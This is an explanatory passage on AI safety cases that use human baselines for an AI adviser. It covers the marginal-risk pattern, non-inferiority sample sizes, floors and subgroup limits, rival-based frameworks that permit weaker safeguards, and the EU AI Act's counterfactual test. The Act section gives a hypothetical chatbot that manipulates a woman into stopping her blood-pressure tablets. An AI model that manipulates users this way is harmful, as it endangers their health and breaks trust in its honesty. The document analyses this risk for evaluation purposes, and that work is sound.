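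Some parts of a baseline go out of date faster than others, so the evaluator should record when each one was measured. Use of AI by British family doctors doubled in about a year, which suggests checking at least once a year how much the human sources use AI. The mix of alternatives can change just as fast. A helpline's answer rate can change within a month if it loses staff or becomes better known.

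Some events call for a new measurement immediately. A revised medical guideline can make previously safe advice unsafe, and a launch in another country or to a younger age group brings in users with different alternatives. A new version of the AI requires a new AI score, but the human baseline can stay the same unless the new version attracts different users or different questions.

An archive from 2021 remains a valid record of advice in 2021, but it can serve as a baseline for today's users only as long as the people and services they would turn to still give that advice.

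## Using the baseline in a deployment risk case

A developer can use a human baseline to argue that an AI adviser is safe enough to release because the human advice it would replace is no better. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's science agency CSIRO, published a template for such arguments, which they call the marginal-risk pattern. They designed it for tasks without a reliable set of right answers, but it also suits advice that raters can mark as safe or unsafe.

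### The marginal-risk pattern

| Part | What the developer provides | Example for advice on minor illness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the AI is at least as safe as a named comparator at a named task | British adults get unsafe advice no more than 2 percentage points more often than they would without the AI |
| Comparative argument | Proof that both did the same task under similar conditions, and an account of any differences | Both received the same scripted cases and could ask questions |
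| Statistical argument | A result showing that the difference stays within a margin set in advance | The upper confidence limit is below 2 points |
| Justification of the comparator | Reasons why this is the right alternative | Data on whom these users would have asked |
| Evidence | Protocols, data, analysis code, expert reviews and an independent audit | Records of covert visits, scored AI answers and the raters' agreement |

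Where there are no right answers, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring how stable a system's output is when someone rephrases the input, how well the system does on controlled tasks, and how it behaves when people or other AI systems probe it. Evaluators of advice can usually do better by scripting a case and agreeing on the safe answer beforehand.

The pattern addresses a common weakness in claims that a system is "no worse" than a baseline. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that these claims often lacked a numerical limit or any account of how well the baseline system had been checked.

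Even a sound comparison is only part of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases that rest on tests at the point of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. The safety case for an AI adviser should therefore also explain what the developer did to prevent dangerous advice and how the developer will look for it after release. Otherwise the case may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

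### Two hundred invented tenders

Lee and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two people normally score each bid independently, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. The researchers gave 200 synthetic tenders to pairs of human reviewers and to pairs of one person and the AI. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the mixed pairs. The accepted margin was 5%, and they concluded that the mixed process was no worse and was safe to adopt.

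The paper never defines inconsistency, which makes this result hard to interpret. The 2.8% figure can't simply be the share of the 200 tenders on which two reviewers differed by more than a set amount, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a rule of that kind, in which reviewers score applications from 1 to 5 and a gap of more than, say, one point brings in a third reviewer. The 2.8% could be an average over several criteria or repeated runs, or the average size of the gap between scores.

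The margin is a bigger problem. In the pattern, it limits the difference between the AI and the comparator, but in the tender case Lee and colleagues compared the 5% with the mixed pairs' own rate of 2.8% instead of with the difference of −0.2 points. This usefully shows that inconsistency stayed below a ceiling, but it doesn't show that the AI is no worse than a person. Mixed pairs with a rate of 4.9% would also have passed, although that is over 60% higher than the human rate.

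Applying the 5-point margin to the difference would be even more lenient. The mixed pairs could then have a rate of almost 8%, more than two and a half times the human rate, and still count as "no worse". A margin larger than the baseline can't support a claim of "no worse" in the ordinary sense.

The sample was also small. If the figures were rates among 200 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 points, so the true rate for mixed pairs could be double the human rate. Consistency is also a weak measure of safety, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

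Lee and colleagues didn't justify their choice of comparator, on the grounds that procurement policy already accepts review by two people. Chen and colleagues also assume that the human process carries tolerable risk, though they concede that people usually accept such processes because nothing has gone badly wrong or they have no better option. Developers of AI advisers can't make that assumption. Covert visits have shown how poor accepted sources of advice can be, and comparing the AI with the wrong source can reverse the result.

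### Testing whether the AI is no worse

Finding no significant difference between an AI and people doesn't show that the AI is no worse. If each gives unsafe advice in 20 of 100 cases, the confidence interval for the difference is plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the AI could still give unsafe advice much more often than people do.

A non-inferiority test deals with this by requiring evidence that the AI isn't worse by more than a set amount. The evaluator chooses the non-inferiority margin before seeing any results, then calculates a confidence interval for the AI's unsafe-advice rate minus the human rate. The AI passes only if the whole interval is below the margin. The number of cases needed in each arm, AI and human, is approximately:

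n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + h(1 − h)] / (δ − (a − h))²

Here *a* and *h* are the true unsafe-advice rates of the AI and the humans, and δ is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the evaluator accepts a 2.5% chance of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if the evaluator wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of passing an AI whose true rates are *a* and *h*. If both rates are 20% and the margin is 5 points:

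n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 1,005

| Unsafe rate in both arms | Margin | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 1,005 |
| 3% | 1.5 points | 2,031 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 6,217 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 62,729 |

The required sample size depends heavily on how safe the AI really is. In the 20% example, the study needs 493 cases per arm if the AI is 2 percentage points safer than people, but 2,892 if it is 2 points less safe.

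The human arm usually costs more. Testing the AI on far more cases reduces the number of human cases needed, but even with unlimited AI cases, the evaluator in the 20% example would still need 503 human ones. Visiting the same clinics repeatedly increases the number needed. With three visits per clinic and a within-clinic correlation of 0.3, 1,608 visits provide as much information as 1,005 independent ones.

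The formula accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the mix of alternatives or in the corrections for bias, so an AI can pass the test and still be worse than what its users would otherwise have had.

Vague cases, careless participants and unreliable raters tend to make two groups look alike. These flaws make it harder for a trial to show that a treatment works, but they can help an AI pass a non-inferiority test, so a developer who wants a pass has little incentive to fix them.

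The margin should depend on how much extra harm would be acceptable, which is easier to judge when the margin is expressed as a number of people. If a million users ask about urgent symptoms, a 5-percentage-point margin allows up to 50,000 more of them to be left exposed to serious harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

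### When the harm is rare and severe

The most serious failures are too rare for this method. When researchers monitored American crisis lines in 2003 and 2004, helpers told about 3 callers in 1,000 to go through with suicide. A study would need almost 21,000 contacts per arm to show that an AI does this no more than one and a half times as often, but the researchers had analysed 1,431 calls.

Evaluators need far fewer cases if they test only the questions that can lead to serious harm. Suppose 5% of questions are urgent, and advisers give unsafe advice in 20% of those and hardly ever in the rest, for an overall rate of 1%. A test on 1,005 urgent cases per arm with a 5-point margin can rule out an overall increase of more than 0.25 points. Ruling out the same increase with a random sample of all questions would take nearly 25,000 cases per arm. Evaluators still need to check separately that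 the other 95% of questions are low-risk.

For failures that remain rare even in urgent cases, the developer will probably have to set an absolute limit on the AI's failure rate instead of showing that the AI is no worse than people. If the AI passes 3,000 relevant cases without a failure, its true failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This approach is practical because it requires no human arm, but the developer can no longer claim that people do worse.

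### Objections to "no worse than people"

Many people object that poor human advice shouldn't become the standard. If three quarters of pharmacies fail to give adequate advice on a dangerous combination of illness and medicine, an AI that fails equally often is no worse, but it still fails most of the people who ask. Defenders can reply that withdrawing the AI wouldn't give those people a better pharmacist. That is a good reason not to ban the AI, but it doesn't justify leaving it as it is. A developer can correct one model far more easily than anyone can retrain thousands of pharmacists, so it's reasonable to expect more of the model.

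Another objection is that one model can repeat the same error to millions of people. Suppose nurses and an AI both give dangerous answers to 1% of questions. The nurses' mistakes are scattered, so someone who asks a second nurse will often get a safe answer. The AI may get the same question wrong nearly every time, so asking again won't help. The expected number of dangerous answers is still the same. The developer can also correct the AI's mistake for everybody at once, but only after somebody notices it. Evaluators should therefore report the AI's worst topics as well as its average performance. They should also test many different cases, since running 50 cases 20 times each provides much less information than running 1,000 separate cases once.

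GovAI points out that the harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of users. If people used to ask 100,000 questions a year and 4% of the answers were unsafe, they got 4,000 unsafe answers. If they now ask an AI 300,000 questions and 2% of the answers are unsafe, they get 6,000. Whether people are worse off depends on what would have happened to those asking the extra 200,000 questions if they had received no advice. Even though each answer is half as likely to be unsafe, the AI has added harm if those people would otherwise have been in no danger, but not if they would have been just as exposed.

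AI can also cause harms that have no human counterpart. GovAI's examples include "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long chatbot use. A security flaw could also expose millions of private conversations at once. The human comparator's rate for such harms is close to zero, so all of the AI's risk of causing them counts as marginal risk. Evaluators can still compare the AI with people, but a rubric built from common human mistakes will miss these harms.

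A privacy breach is also hard to weigh against a missed diagnosis. Chen and colleagues suggest declaring one system better only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, they would call the two systems incomparable and say what further evidence could settle the matter. This rule is stricter than combining the measures into one score, but it prevents a developer from offsetting a serious new harm with many small improvements.

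Finally, an AI may drive out the better sources it was compared with. In the earlier invented example, people without the AI had an unsafe rate of 0.32, and a tenth of users would have called a helpline with an unsafe rate of 0.10. If the helpline closes because fewer people call, and its callers have nobody to ask, their unsafe rate rises to 0.50 and the baseline rises to 0.36. The AI's advantage grows from 7 percentage points to 11, although its advice hasn't improved.

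The developer should keep the baseline from before launch and report it next to each new baseline. If the two differ, the developer should find out whether the AI contributed to the change. It may not have, since human services also close for lack of money or staff.

### A floor, and limits for each group

An absolute floor is a minimum standard that the AI must meet however badly human advisers do. For example, a developer might require that the AI be no worse than the weighted human baseline and also give unsafe advice in no more than 2% of emergencies.

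A floor can keep an AI from people it would help. If people who would otherwise ask nobody have an unsafe rate of 50% and the AI's is 25%, a floor of 10% would block the AI even though it would halve their risk. The case for a strict floor is strongest when the AI has an easy way to meet it. Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance doesn't require a difficult diagnosis, so there is little excuse for failing. Where no such fallback exists, a developer might reasonably accept a weaker floor for a limited time, or release the AI only to people who have no better option.

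Separate limits for subgroups protect people who would be worse off with the AI even when it is safer on average. In the invented example, the AI was 7 points safer overall but 15 points worse for people who would have called the helpline. The AI can't identify those users, so developers have to set limits by things they can observe, such as the topic, the user's age group or the country.

Each subgroup needs its own test, which takes many cases. Suppose a developer tests five groups with 1,005 cases per arm in each. If the AI is exactly as safe as people in every group, it has an 80% chance of passing each test but only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% would take roughly 1,700 cases per arm in each group. Widening the margins to avoid this would defeat the purpose of the tests. It's better to test fewer groups properly, starting with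 those that have the most to lose.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and they often compare a model's risk with that of other AI models. GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

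Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It could do so only if this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The argument is that strict safeguards achieve little if a malicious user can switch to another model.

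A company can't justify weakening its safeguards on advice by pointing out that a rival has weakened its own. Someone planning a crime may look for the least protected model, but someone asking about a headache usually takes whatever answer they get. Weaker safeguards would therefore expose the company's own users to harm without making the rival's users any safer.

Comparing each model with the last one can also let risk rise over successive releases. Suppose people give unsafe advice in 12% of cases, the first AI does so in 8%, and a company allows each new model to be up to 1 percentage point worse than the one before. If every model is the full point worse, the rate reaches 13% after five more releases, which is worse than people, although every model passed. If the company had kept comparing models with people, and required only that they be no worse, it would have approved the first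 four of these releases and stopped the fifth.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, counting rivals' expected releases in the baseline could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warn of the same effect for catastrophic risks.

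The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. In an exchange under the post, three developers each have an independent 80% risk. If that is the risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one developer stopped. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points. This is a strong objection to using marginal risk alone. Adding an absolute limit answers it, because no sensible limit would allow an 80% risk.

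Few companies have set such limits clearly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks, and all got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

The ratchet can also affect the checks a model has to pass. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, proposes the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for models well behind them. So a developer could wait until rivals' closed models were well ahead, then release the same model with lighter checks. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause later.

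A fixed baseline without AI keeps the standard from slipping as each new chatbot is compared with earlier ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert review, and then adds the models' effect. Developers of AI advisers can likewise start by estimating the risk when people rely on human advice. They should still report a comparison with other chatbots, since many users would switch to one, but passing that comparison shouldn't be enough for release.

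### "Would not have otherwise taken"

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act also contains a counterfactual test. It prohibits AI systems that use "manipulative or deceptive techniques" to cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Tappin reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, and that a company can break the rule without intending to. An honest mistake about a drug dose wouldn't normally break it, because the AI would also have to use a manipulative or deceptive technique.

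Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" means. It could mean without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with whatever other information the person would have found. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a woman into stopping her blood-pressure tablets. If she would otherwise have asked nobody and carried on taking them, the chatbot changed her decision. If she would otherwise have read a forum that persuaded her to stop as well, a company could argue that the chatbot didn't change her decision.

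A baseline can provide evidence about groups of users, but rarely about one person. Imagine a randomised trial in which 12% of people stop their tablets after using the chatbot and 8% stop after using their usual sources. At least a third of those who stopped after using the chatbot would have continued without it, though nobody could say which. If the control group were instead sent to a forum and 12% of them also stopped, the trial wouldn't show that the chatbot had changed anyone's decision. The choice of comparator could therefore decide a case. As of mid-2026, Tappin knew of no major enforcement decision that had settled the question.

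### What to report

Readers can judge a "no worse" claim only if they know how the people in the comparison did the task. *HumanVQA* compared 20 AI models with people on questions about images. Of these models, 13 scored higher than people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 scored higher than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Its audit of benchmark reports found that they almost never stated a time limit, and that 28 of the 49 with a human baseline omitted the number of participants.

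Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers with a human baseline should describe the participants, give their results, explain how the human test differed from the AI's, and say how the researchers elicited the human performance. Developers without one should explain why it wouldn't be appropriate or feasible and offer another point of comparison. These items cover only reporting, so a developer can follow all of them and still have a poor baseline. They also leave out things that matter for advice, such as whether a human adviser would have been available.

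A report on an AI adviser should cover the following:

- **Claim:** the exact AI version, users, topics and period it covers.
- **Comparator:** the mix of alternatives, how the researchers measured it, and whether "without the AI" means without this product or without any AI.
- **People:** how many advisers took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and how many refused.
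- **Conditions:** time per case, pay, permitted tools (including AI), and whether advisers knew it was a test.
- **Reach:** how many attempts to get advice failed, and how the analysis counted them.
- **Cases and scoring:** where the cases came from, the definition of serious harm, the raters' agreement, and every difference between the human and AI tests.
- **Results:** both unsafe-advice rates with their confidence intervals, for each alternative and subgroup as well as overall.
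- **Limits:** the margin, the floor and the subgroup limits, with the reasons for each and the date on which the developer set them.
- **Weak points:** the assumptions that could reverse the conclusion, and how far each would have to change to do so.
- **Interests:** who paid for the study, who analysed the data, and whether outsiders can check it.
- **Expiry:** when the developer will repeat the measurements, and what would make it restrict or withdraw the AI sooner.
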